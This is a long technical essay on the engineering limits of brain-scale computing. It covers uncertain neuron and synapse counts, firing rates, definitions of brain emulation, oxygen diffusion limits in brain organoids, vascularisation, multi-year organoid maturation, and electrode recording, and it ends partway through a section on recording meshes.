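# Engineering limits of brain-scale computing and what they mean for machine intelligence timelines

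## What a brain-sized machine would have to match

Brain-scale computing means trying to build a machine that matches the human brain on some stated measure, such as its number of nerve cells, the number of connections between them, or the rate at which signals cross those connections. People have proposed three ways to do it: growing living neural tissue, designing chips that imitate nerve cells, and copying a real brain into software. Neuroscientists would like a brain they can experiment on freely, clinicians would like a quick test bed for treatments, and some AI researchers hope that a system with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on copying brains into software.

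The brain's own numbers set the target for all of this work, and several of them are less certain than their constant repetition suggests.

### How neurons signal

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It collects input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along another branching fibre, the axon. When the combined input pushes the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon. The spike reaches other neurons at connections called synapses. At most synapses, the spike triggers the release of a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell and slightly raises or lowers its voltage. This release is unreliable, and Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, assumed that a cortical synapse fails to respond to half of the spikes that reach it.

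Synapses also change with use, and neuroscientists regard lasting changes of this kind, called plasticity, as the main basis of learning. A synapse therefore both passes signals on and holds part of what the network has learned, jobs that an ordinary computer divides between processor and memory. Most of what researchers know about plasticity comes from cell cultures and living animals. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review from December 2025, describes knowledge of synaptic physiology in the human brain as still limited.

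### The quantities and their error bars

The standard count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, puts 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet, and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the brain. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons. These figures come from turning each region into a uniform suspension and counting the neurons in samples of it. Textbooks before 2009 gave 100 billion, but none of the senior neuroscientists Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked in 2007 could name an original source for that number.

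Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, re-examined the data behind the newer figure and found that it came from four male brains, which show only that the average lies between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with the true mean likely between about 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap. Still, this uncertainty is less than a factor of two and would not change plans for a brain-sized machine much, and the synapses are a bigger problem.

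Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain, so researchers estimate the number by multiplying the density in small samples by the volume of tissue. Lennie used 700 million synapses and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, or 17,500 synapses per neuron. He treated the cortex as a sheet with an area of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres, which gives about 330 trillion synapses for the cortex alone. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which would lower that total by only about 6%.

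Other published numbers are less consistent. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) collected estimates ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. One of his sources, a leading textbook, gives 100 trillion synapses for the entire brain, while another gives 150 trillion for the neocortex alone, so at least one must be wrong. The range most often quoted for the whole brain, 100 to 1,000 trillion, reflects this disagreement.

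The top of that range looks too high, though. It requires the average neuron to have tens of thousands of synapses, but four in five neurons are in the cerebellum, which weighs 154 grams. At 30,000 synapses per neuron, counting each synapse once even though two neurons share it, the cerebellum would need to pack synapses about ten times as densely as the cortex does. Most cerebellar neurons are tiny, and the cerebellum has roughly 1/35 as much tissue per neuron as the cortex. A few hundred trillion synapses for the whole brain is a safer working estimate.

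The brain's volume and power use are less disputed. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives 1,200 cubic centimetres and about 15 watts, while *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 1,350 cubic centimetres and 15 to 25 watts. The usual round figure for power is 20 watts, about what a dim light bulb draws.

Firing rates are harder to pin down because estimates vary with the method. Cortical neurons in a monkey performing a task can briefly fire up to 100 times a second. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites individual rates from 0.15 to 16 spikes per second, with means of 1.5 to 4. Lennie estimated the mean rate from the human cortex's energy supply. He subtracted the energy that cells use for upkeep and for holding their resting voltage, which left about 13% for spikes. Dividing this remainder by the energy per spike and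 by 19 billion cortical neurons gave a mean of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one spike per neuron every six seconds. When he adjusted all his uncertain parameters to lower the energy per spike, the mean rose only to 0.94.

### Synaptic events per second

Multiplying the number of synapses by the mean firing rate gives an estimate of how often spikes arrive at synapses across the whole brain. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* proposes using this rate to compare brains with supercomputers, since a standard benchmark already measures how many links of a network a computer can follow each second. The mean firing rate is a stand-in for how often a typical synapse carries a spike, which nobody has managed to measure.

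In Lennie's estimate, the cortex has 330 trillion synapses and its neurons average 0.16 spikes per second, so about 53 trillion spikes arrive at synapses every second. If half of them trigger no neurotransmitter release, about 27 trillion have an effect. Lennie also estimates that the cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, or roughly 9 of its 20 watts. That works out to about 0.17 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per arriving spike, including the energy used to maintain the cells.

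Other published inputs move the answer a long way.

| Synapses | At 0.16 spikes per second | At 0.94 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 16 trillion events per second | 94 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 330 trillion | 53 trillion | 310 trillion | 1,300 trillion |
| 1,000 trillion | 160 trillion | 940 trillion | 4,000 trillion |

The lowest and highest event rates in the table differ by a factor of 250, so any claim that a machine has reached "the brain's" event rate depends on which cell is chosen. Energy limits can guide the choice. On Lennie's best estimate, a cortex averaging 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and his most lenient assumptions raise that limit to only 3.1. If the energy accounting is sound, a human cortex could not reach the firing rate in the right-hand column. Electrode recordings probably overstate the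 average because electrodes find active cells more easily than silent ones. Every column has the weakness of applying cortical rates to the whole brain, which assumes that the cerebellum behaves like the cortex.

The brain's signal traffic is also uneven, which averages don't show. Lennie calculated that the normal energy supply allows only about 1 cortical neuron in 312 to send a strong signal (ten spikes in a fifth of a second) at any one time, and only if all the others stay silent. A machine whose communication links could carry only the average load would jam wherever a burst occurred.

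Converting events per second into a computing requirement depends on how much computation each event involves, which in turn depends on how much biological detail matters. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines this question at length.

### Why "brain-scale" has no single meaning

Whether a brain reaches human scale depends on which neurons are counted. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex alone.

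A machine can match a brain's neuron and synapse counts and still use far more power. IBM once ran a "cat-scale" simulation of a cortex, with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. According to *AHaH Computing*, it took 147,456 processors, which drew about 2.9 megawatts, and a human-scale cortex running in real time on the same technology would need over 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

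Speed is a separate requirement. Researchers measure it by the slowdown, which is the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. At a slowdown of 100, a machine needs 100 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. A network with the right number of neurons and synapses may run at a slowdown in the hundreds. Its synapses may also be fixed, in which case it cannot learn at any speed. Even a network that matches the brain's size and speed and can learn may produce nothing anyone would call behaviour, because its connections are random or because it has no senses and no body to act with.

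Zanichelli and colleagues showed the same difficulty by scoring published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some of the features they looked for appeared in no model. For these reasons, "brain-scale" is only informative when the measure is stated, such as neurons, synapses or events per second.

### Three routes

The first route is to grow neural tissue. Researchers can turn stem cells into neurons and let them form networks, either flat on a dish or as brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional tissues that develop some features of the brain. A grid of electrical contacts called an electrode array records from nearby neurons and stimulates them. Living tissue already has real synapses and plasticity, and researchers can use these without understanding how they work. But they have to keep the tissue alive as it gets bigger, get signals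 in and out, and get the culture to learn something useful.

Neuromorphic hardware uses the brain's working principles without reproducing its cells. These chips keep memory beside the circuits that calculate, and their artificial neurons communicate by spikes or similar sparse events, so a silent neuron uses little energy. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (2013) treats a spike as effectively a digital event and warns that a power budget must cover sending these events and reading memory as well as the calculation itself. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) supports this warning with evidence from biology. A neuromorphic designer does not need a map of anyone's brain, but does need a way to set billions of connections so that the system performs some task.

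Software emulation tries to reproduce a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues break the task into three capabilities. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After its death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image these to trace the connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Then they build a computer model with that wiring and adjust it until its activity resembles the recordings. The wiring alone does not show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each cell fires. Of the three routes, this one requires the most measurement, and it is the only one that aims to reproduce a particular brain.

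### Simulation and emulation

Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between simulation and emulation, which people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the causes inside it. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

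Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. Max Schons, who led the project, applied the distinction to current AI in a May 2026 article published by the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation. He called large language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour with an architecture unlike the brain's.

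An emulation reproduces a brain "at a chosen level of detail", so almost any model could qualify unless a minimum level is set. The report therefore defines a "minimal brain emulation". On its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues list five requirements, which correspond to five of the seven scales the report uses to grade how closely a model represents a brain.

| Feature | Low end of the scale | Minimal brain emulation | High end of the scale |
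|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons covered | A small circuit | Approximately all of the brain's | Roughly the whole body's |
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Cell types | One | A diversity of types | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Neuron model | Units without spikes | At least point neurons | Neurons divided into compartments |
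| Timing | No time, or only "before" and "after" | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | Fixed synapses | Not among the five | Connections that grow and disappear |
| Neuromodulation | None | Not among the five | Several interacting systems with feedback |

A point neuron is a model of a neuron with no spatial structure. It adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Neuromodulation is the action of chemicals such as dopamine, which change how neurons respond to their other inputs.

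The requirement for an accurate connectome rules out every existing human-sized model, because the largest piece of human brain anyone has imaged at the resolution of synapses is about one cubic millimetre. The other requirements are lenient enough that a model with fixed synapses could meet them, even though it would form no lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues say explicitly that meeting all the requirements does not make an emulation faithful. They measure faithfulness separately, by how well a model's predictions match the biological original.

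The two versions of the report define "whole brain" differently. The report itself requires at least 90% of the neurons, while the website requires at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Under the 90% rule, a model of a human brain could leave out 8.6 billion neurons, more than half the number in the cortex, and still count as whole. The website's volume requirement would exclude a model missing half the cortex, since the cortex makes up most of the brain's volume.

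## Growing neural tissue and keeping it alive

To grow a brain organoid, a laboratory gives stem cells a sequence of chemical signals and feeds them for months. The cells arrange themselves into something like a piece of fetal brain. Undark (2026) described a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University with 500 to 600 organoids growing at once, each about a millimetre wide at one month old. An ordinary organoid has no blood supply, so it depends on oxygen that soaks in from the surrounding liquid. This limits its size far more than the supply of cells does.

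### From stem cells to tissue

Growing neural tissue can start with a blood sample. Researchers reprogram the blood cells into pluripotent stem cells, which can multiply and then turn into many other cell types. Cells are plentiful at this stage, but they carry the donor's genes. *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids* (Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) lists differences between donors among the reasons organoids vary.

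The next step is aggregation. *Human-biased MEIS1 expression by a promoter noncoding RNA*, a genetics paper from 2026, contains a typical recipe. The researchers separated the stem cells with an enzyme and put about 10,000 into each well of a 96-well plate coated to stop cells from sticking. They kept the plate on a shaker, and within 24 hours the cells in each well had clumped into a floating sphere. Each well yields one organoid, and the number of cells in the well sets its starting size.

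Patterning then determines what kind of tissue the sphere becomes. For the first week or so, the researchers added two drugs that block signals that would steer the cells away from becoming nervous tissue. On day 9 they embedded each sphere in a drop of Matrigel, a gel of proteins. *Modeling perinatal brain injury with human brain organoids* explains that the gel helps the cells keep a consistent orientation and form rosettes, rings of cells that resemble a cross-section of the early embryo's neural tube. The researchers then added growth factors for two more weeks.

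Laboratories have to choose between variety and uniformity. In unguided protocols, the cells develop on their own, and each organoid contains a mixture of cells of different origin. Guided protocols push all the cells towards one region, such as the cortex or spinal cord, so the organoids are more predictable but represent less of the brain.

The last stage is months of culture, during which stem-like cells called radial glia produce neurons. The neurons migrate outward along the radial glia's fibres and settle in layers, starting with the deepest. According to *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, growth usually levels off after several months.

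Reviewers disagree somewhat about how uniform organoids are. *Old enough to be a model* describes the mix of cell types as reproducible across organoids, while Vijakumaran and colleagues still regard reproducibility as limited by differences between donors, uneven differentiation and small changes in protocol. Both could be right, because two organoids can contain the same proportions of c ​​​​​​ell types and still differ in size, shape and wiring. Matching proportions may be enough for a drug test, but wiring would also matter in a computing system built from thousands of organoids.

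### How far oxygen reaches

The oxygen limit follows from a short calculation. Take a sphere of tissue with radius R, surrounded by liquid that keeps the oxygen concentration at its surface at C. Oxygen diffuses through the tissue with diffusivity D, and the cells use it at a constant rate M per unit of volume. Once the levels have settled, the oxygen crossing any inner sphere of radius r must equal what the cells inside that sphere use:

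4πr² × D × (dc/dr) = (4/3)πr³ × M

The concentration gradient at radius r is therefore Mr/3D. Adding this up from the centre to the surface gives a total drop in concentration of MR²/6D. The centre runs out of oxygen when the drop equals C, which happens at the critical radius:

R = √(6DC/M)

*Allometric Scaling of physiologically-relevant organoids* puts C at 0.2 moles per cubic metre, the most oxygen that water can hold in contact with air. It gives D as 1.07 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second in living tissue and 3 × 10⁻⁹ in water, so 2 × 10⁻⁹ is a middle value. For the adult brain, the textbook rate of 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams per minute gives an M of 0.026 moles per cubic metre per second. Calculating M from the brain's power use gives nearly the same value. Burning glucose releases about 470 kilojoules per mole of oxygen, so a brain that uses 15 watts in 1,200 cubic centimetres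 has an M of 0.027.

With these values the critical radius is 0.30 millimetres. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of M, so tissue that uses a quarter as much oxygen can grow twice as wide. Stem cells use much less oxygen than adult brain tissue. Multiplying the cell density in *Allometric Scaling* by the paper's maximum oxygen uptake per cell gives an M of about 0.007.

| Tissue | M (mol/m³/s) | Largest diameter with D = 2 × 10⁻⁹ | With D = 1.07 × 10⁻⁹ |
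|---|---|---|---|
| Adult brain | 0.026 | 0.61 mm | 0.44 mm |
| Half the adult rate | 0.013 | 0.86 mm | 0.63 mm |
| Stem cells | 0.007 | 1.2 mm | 0.86 mm |

The best check on these figures is *Computational modeling of necrosis in neural organoids*, a 2025 paper that fits the balance between oxygen use and diffusion to dead areas measured in real organoids by fluorescent imaging. It compares still liquid, shaking and flow around the organoid, and reports that none of them prevents cell death beyond a diameter of about 0.8 millimetres, which is within the table's range. Vijakumaran and colleagues cite other modelling that puts the limit for a uniform sphere of neurons at 1.4 millimetres, which would fit an M of about 0.005 at the middle value of D.

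The formula's simplifications affect the critical radius in opposite directions. It assumes that the surface gets all the oxygen the liquid can hold, but a deep layer of still medium above the organoid reduces the supply. It also assumes that cells consume oxygen at the full rate until none is left. In *Allometric Scaling*, uptake is only half its maximum even at the surface concentration, which would raise the critical radius by at least 40%. However, Bonneuil, Katiyar and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity and limitations of microfluidic flow to increase solute transport*, consider a constant rate a good approximation for oxygen. Glucose seems to matter less. *Mathematical Models of Organoid Cultures* reports that McMurtrey (2015), in *Analytic and Numerical Models of Oxygen and Nutrient Diffusion, Metabolism Dynamics*, found oxygen to be the tighter constraint on growth.

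Real organoids often reach 3 to 4 millimetres, well past the limit, partly because they aren't uniform. Neurons, which use the most energy, tend to sit near the surface, while the interior holds less active cells or fluid-filled cavities. The other reason is that much of the interior is dying or dead. Dead cells at the centre form a necrotic core, with a shell of living tissue around it.

In Bonneuil and colleagues' equations, the thickness of this shell approaches √(2DC/M) when the core is large, whatever the size of the organoid. With the middle value of D, that is 0.18 millimetres at the adult rate and 0.34 at the stem-cell rate. The observed range is similar. Vijakumaran and colleagues report that only cells within 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of the surface get enough oxygen and nutrients. A sphere with the volume of a human brain would be 13 centimetres across, and at the adult rate less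 than 1% of it would be alive.

Low oxygen also damages tissue well before it kills cells. It slows the multiplication of the intermediate cells that produce most of the cortex's neurons. In one experiment, when researchers returned oxygen-starved organoids to normal oxygen levels, cells started dividing again, but one class of mature neuron remained scarce. An organoid whose oxygen is restored late may therefore look healthy but still lack cells it should have made earlier.

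### Slices, smaller tissue and printed channels

Cutting the tissue is the most direct remedy. In work that Vijakumaran and colleagues review, Giandomenico and colleagues sliced cerebral organoids and laid the slices on a porous membrane with medium below and air above. Slices in this kind of culture are usually 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres thick. Far more neurons survived than in submerged organoids, and they grew long axons in bundles and stayed active for months. Oxygen still reached the cells only by diffusion, but over a much shorter distance.

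The same reasoning as for the sphere gives the maximum thickness of a sheet fed from both faces as √(8DC/M), or 0.35 millimetres at the adult rate. The sheet can be any width. Lennie estimates the cortex's volume at 475 cubic centimetres, which would cover only 1.4 square metres at that thickness. Keeping a cortex's worth of tissue alive in sheets is therefore conceivable, but the cortex is 2.5 millimetres thick and neurons connect across its whole depth. Slicing cuts those connections and injures cells near the blade, so laboratories typically do it only about once a month. Vijakumaran and colleagues call slices less suitable for long studies, although some in their survey lasted eight to ten months.

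Researchers can also keep the tissue small from the start or change its shape. One group routinely trimmed its organoids to a smaller diameter, after which more cells divided and the necrotic core shrank. Birey and Paşca rested fused forebrain organoids on a membrane at the surface of the medium, where they partly flattened and survived for three to six months. *Protocol for minimizing necrotic core formation in iPSC-derived cortical organoids* (2026) describes a way to avoid the core without slicing. These methods also rely on diffusion alone. They suit a laboratory that wants many healthy samples, but small organoids have little room for a brain's larger structures and long connections.

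A printed scaffold allows thicker tissue by bringing culture medium inside it. *Vascular network-inspired diffusible scaffolds for engineering functional midbrain organoids* (2025) describes midbrain organoids grown in ordinary well plates around a printed network of tubes with meshed walls. The organoids developed almost no necrosis, and their neurons were more mature and more active than those in conventional organoids. Their response to the opioid fentanyl was also closer to that of real neural tissue. Oxygen diffuses into the tissue from the tubes, as it does from the outer surface, so the design needs no pump. A much larger piece of tissue would probably need one, because the cells would use up the oxygen in the still medium deep inside the tubes.

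### Blood vessels and pumps

Many groups have tried to get organoids to grow their own blood vessels, using the endothelial cells that line them. Navarro, Crilly and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral Organoids with Integrated Endothelial Networks Emulate the Neurovascular Unit*, surrounded developing organoids with droplets of gel that slowly broke down and released human endothelial cells. The cells formed networks inside the tissue, and up to three times fewer cells died by apoptosis, the cell's self-destruct programme, than in organoids without them. The treated organoids also took in more medium, but this is weaker evidence of working vessels than flow through them would be, and Navarro and colleagues list the lack of such flow among the field's difficulties.

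A few groups have moved fluid through vessels in organoids. *Human in vitro models of neurovasculature* describes how Cakir and colleagues engineered stem cells to switch on ETV2, a gene that drives vessel formation, so that a vascular network developed along with the organoid. To test whether the vessels were hollow, they held organoids between two filters and pumped dextran, a sugar polymer used as a tracer, through them. Fluid did flow through the vessels, but this test falls far short of feeding the tissue for months. Salmon and colleagues passed vascular cells over an organoid on a chip. The vessels that formed could carry fluid, but they penetrated only about 0.04 millimetres into the organoid, where diffusion from the surface would have supplied the cells anyway.

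Trying to feed neural tissue can also harm it. Ham and colleagues used a growth factor to produce vessel-like structures, and some cells partly lost their neuronal identity, according to *Advances in three-dimensional modeling of ischemic injury*.

Grafting an organoid into an animal supplies the organoid with real blood. In 2018, Mansour and colleagues transplanted human brain organoids into the brains of adult mice, and imaging of the living animals showed active neural networks and working blood vessels inside the grafts. *Next‐Generation Strategies for Neural Repair and Regeneration* adds that grafts in rodents can form functional synapses with the host's neurons, though differences in gene expression between species may alter how the human tissue develops. Grafting supplies blood more convincingly than the other remedies, but it can't be used to build anything large, because the graft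 has to fit inside the host's skull and the host's heart has to supply its blood.

The remaining option is pumped perfusion, which drives fluid through channels in or around the tissue. Pumping fluid around the outside gives modest gains. Bonneuil and colleagues compared two organoid studies. In one, a steady flow increased organoid diameters by a fifth but did not prevent a necrotic core. In the other, a faster, oscillating flow increased diameters by a third and prevented the core. In their model, corners and other places where liquid recirculates can multiply the required flow by up to 100.

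Channels inside the tissue avoid the diffusion limit. In 2023, Grebenyuk and colleagues embedded fine channels in soft material and connected them to external pumps. With medium flowing through the channels, fewer cells died in the interior and the tissue matured further. *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids*, which reviews this work, also describes branching channels that kept fluid moving through pieces of gel a centimetre or more across. The experiment with branching channels did not use neural tissue, however, and the review warns that rigidly placed channels can interfere with how organoids assemble themselves.

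If the tissue used oxygen at the adult rate, channels 0.05 millimetres wide and 0.25 millimetres apart would just about supply the cells between them, as long as the medium stayed rich in oxygen along the whole length of each channel. A brain-sized piece of 1,200 cubic centimetres would need 19 kilometres of channel. It would use about 31 micromoles of oxygen a second, so a pump would have to deliver more than 9 litres of medium a minute even if the cells extracted all the oxygen from it.

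A real brain needs less than a litre of blood a minute because haemoglobin lets blood carry roughly 40 times as much oxygen as culture medium. Saturating the medium with pure oxygen instead of air would cut the required flow to a fifth, but Vijakumaran and colleagues point out that even air exposes cells to more oxygen than they get in the brain, which risks oxidative damage. An artificial oxygen carrier looks like a better option for large tissue.

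Large perfused tissue may still be possible, and the centimetre-scale gels are encouraging. But Song, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Vascularised Brain Organoids*, still consider the structure, function and long-term stability of natural vessels hard to replicate.

### Growing up at human speed

A good supply of oxygen and nutrients would not make the tissue mature quickly. Most protocols produce cells that resemble those in the cortex of a second-trimester fetus, which is far less developed than a brain that can learn arithmetic. The exact fetal age depends on the comparison. *Opportunities and challenges in studying non-coding RNAs using neural organoid models* cites one study that matched three-month-old organoids to fetal cortex about 11 weeks after conception, and another that matched slightly younger organoids to 19 to 24 weeks.

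Until August 2026, it was unclear whether organoids could get much further. That month, Irene Faravelli, Noelia Antón-Bolaños and colleagues in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard published *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years* in *Nature*. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) reports that some organoids survived for nearly six years. The previous record was 694 days.

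Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record* describes a study of 34 organoids at eight ages between six months and five years. The researchers measured which genes were active in individual cells and, with earlier data included, had nearly 425,000 cells from 110 organoids. They also measured DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that change on a predictable schedule and can therefore be used to estimate biological age. The organoids' biological age matched their time in culture, and their cells acquired features seen in the brain after birth.

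A separate test suggested that the cells themselves set the timing. The researchers mixed neural progenitors (cells that produce neurons) from nine-month-old organoids with progenitors from 15-day-old ones. The older progenitors skipped the early steps and within two weeks produced cell types that normally appear at about two months.

The oldest organoids lived for nearly six years, but they were not working neural networks for all that time. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that they began losing neuronal signals at around one year, when, in Arlotta's words, "the neurons were suffering". Her team then grew a new set in a medium with less glucose and a more natural balance of ions, which encourages neurons to fire. At one year, all the organoids in this medium showed vigorous bursts of electrical activity, while none of those in the standard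 medium did. The activity continued for at least two years.

Two years is the better figure for how long the tissue keeps functioning, and five or six for how long it survives and its cells keep maturing. Alysson Muotri, an organoid researcher outside the team, also told The Transmitter that active genes are an imperfect guide to which proteins a cell contains, and that the field should measure them directly.

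The human pace of development is a serious drawback for anyone hoping to manufacture neural tissue. More incubators would produce more organoids but would not make them mature any sooner. Tissue with the features of a young child's cortex would take years to grow, and a flaw in the recipe might go unnoticed until the second year. Muotri calls a five-year wait impractical, and Arlotta does not expect others to repeat it.

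The mixing experiment suggests a possible way round this, because cells with the right history can skip ahead in development, but those older cells had already spent nine months in culture. Arlotta wants to find out how to speed up development. She also asks about the result, and nobody knows yet whether it would be the same brain or one with different features.

### Counting up to 86 billion

Harvard FAS reports that each of the long-lived organoids has more than 1 million cells. Some of these are glia, the brain's support cells, and neurons tend to die sooner than glia. Even if all 1 million were neurons, it would take about 86,000 organoids to match the human brain's 86 billion. At the density in *Allometric Scaling*, an organoid one millimetre wide would hold only about 130,000 cells, so Undark's figure of "millions" for month-old organoids of that size is probably too high.

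A company with enough money and automation could plausibly grow 86,000 organoids, though feeding them for years would be expensive. That is roughly 150 times the number growing in the Johns Hopkins laboratory, but they would fill only about 900 of the 96-well plates used for aggregation. At 10,000 stem cells per well, they would start from fewer than a billion cells.

The harder problem is that the resulting 86 billion cells would not much resemble a brain. Cell density is one sign of this. An organoid has about 250,000 cells per cubic millimetre, compared with 40,000 neurons in adult human cortex. The cortical figure excludes glia, which explains part of the difference. Much of the rest is due to the dendrites, axons and thousands of synapses per neuron that take up space in adult cortex and that young tissue has yet to grow.

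The layers in cortical organoids are also incomplete. *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology* reports that these organoids reproduce several features of development, including migrating neurons and the beginnings of distinct layers. However, Vijakumaran and colleagues say that organoids often have plenty of the deep-layer neurons that form first but fail to develop the upper layers that form last, which they attribute to the shortage of oxygen.

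Building a brain from organoids would require the right proportions of regions as well as the right kinds. The cortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so 86,000 cortical organoids would contain about five cortices' worth of cells and no cerebellum. A builder would need a reliable recipe for each region and a way to place the regions so that they could connect.

Long tracts, the bundles of axons that link distant brain regions, may be the hardest part to supply. Sliced organoids have grown similar bundles, but only within a single piece of tissue. In a human brain, these axons run many centimetres between regions, but they find their targets early in development, while the distances are still short. Organoids kept in 86,000 separate wells would have no axons longer than a few millimetres and none running from one organoid to another.

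## Getting signals in and out, and joining pieces of tissue

Computing with living tissue requires reading its spikes and triggering new ones. The equipment that does this can also connect organoids in separate wells, with a computer detecting activity in one and stimulating another in response. Researchers can also join organoids directly, by fusing them or growing axons between them.

### How an electrode records and stimulates

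When a neuron fires, the current crossing its membrane briefly changes the voltage in the fluid outside. A metal contact nearby picks up this change without touching the cell. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the signal right beside a neuron at 0.1 to 1 millivolt and describes it as shrinking by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 28 micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre. If the strongest signals are 100 times the noise, a contact can detect neurons out to a distance of

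r = 28 × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometres

Better amplifiers would not extend this reach much. Even a tenfold improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio would increase it to only about 190 micrometres.

In mouse cortex, a sphere with a radius of 130 micrometres contains about 800 neurons, so one contact usually senses several cells. Spike sorting software tries to separate their signals by detecting spikes and grouping them by shape. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* explains that this works for neurons within about 50 micrometres of the contact. Spikes from further away, out to about 140 micrometres, still stand out from the noise but can't be assigned to particular cells.

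Recordings miss most neurons even within 50 micrometres of the electrode. At mouse density, that volume should contain nearly 50 neurons, but *Post-explant profiling of subcellular-scale carbon fiber intracortical electrodes and surrounding neurons* reports that spike sorting typically finds between one and six. Some neurons may be silent during the recording, implanted electrodes may have killed others, and the software may be counting cells with similar spikes as one. Nobody has settled how much each of these matters.

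The number of neurons one electrode can distinguish also has a theoretical limit. *Physical principles* treats the electrode as a noisy channel and considers the 400 or so neurons in the outer part of its reach. Reporting whether each of them fired in every millisecond would take 400 kilobits a second, but the channel can carry at most about 40. Ideal compression would reduce this to 20, but real spikes are far from an ideal code. The paper suggests a rough upper limit of about 100 neurons per electrode for sorting, compared with 5 to 10 for existing software.

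Closely spaced contacts make spike sorting easier because each spike appears on several of them, and software can use the differences in size to locate the cell. They can also lead software to split one neuron into several. *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (2026) warns of this error and flags possible duplicates by checking whether two supposed neurons keep firing within a millisecond of each other.

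To stimulate tissue, the equipment sends a short pulse of current through a contact, which makes some nearby neurons fire. The pulse also disturbs the recording, and software can mistake this disturbance for a response. In his Temple University doctoral thesis, *Virtual White Matter*, Khantan (2026) tested for this by silencing cultures with a drug. With simple spike detection, a classifier could still tell above chance which stimulus he had sent, although the neurons weren't responding. A stricter detection method reduced its accuracy to chance. Any claim that a culture "recognised" an electrical input needs a control like this.

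### Chips, meshes and light

A conventional flat array has about 64 contacts spaced 200 micrometres apart. The high-density chip described in *Emergence of Deviance Detection in Cortical Cultures* (2025) has 26,400 contacts spaced 17.5 micrometres apart on an area of 3.85 by 2.1 millimetres, but it can read only 1,024 of them at once. The researchers therefore scanned the whole chip first and chose contacts where the neurons were most active, so the recordings overrepresent active cells. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) analyses recordings of human organoid slices made with the same kind of chip, each with less than 4% of the contacts connected.

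A flat chip touches only one side of a round organoid. In February 2026, a team led by John Rogers and Colin Franz published a soft mesh that starts flat and buckles into a cage around the tissue. According to Northwestern University's *Living 'Mini Brains' Meet Next-Generation Bioelectronics* (2026), one version covered 91% of an organoid's surface and had 240 electrodes, each 10 micrometres wide. Versions with 8 or 32 electrodes picked up only local signals, while the full set recorded waves of activity crossing the whole organoid. The mesh can also stimulate the tissue, and its holes let oxygen and nutrients through.

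The mesh covers 91% of the organoid's surface and is good for following activity across the organoid, but it will miss most individual cells. An organoid one millimetre wide with 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre would have about 220 neurons for every electrode, and the electrodes would be about 110 micrometres apart on average.

Electrodes can also go inside the tissue. In Le Floch (2022), a sheet of stem cells folded around a stretchable electrode mesh as the cells developed into an organoid, and the mesh recorded single cells for six months. Neuroscience News' *3D Bio-Hybrid Device Merges Neurons and Computing* describes a similar scaffold of tiny wires and electrodes, with tens of thousands of neurons growing through it. Embedding the electrodes during growth avoids pushing a probe through finished tissue, but the builder has to choose their positions before knowing where the useful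 neurons will be.

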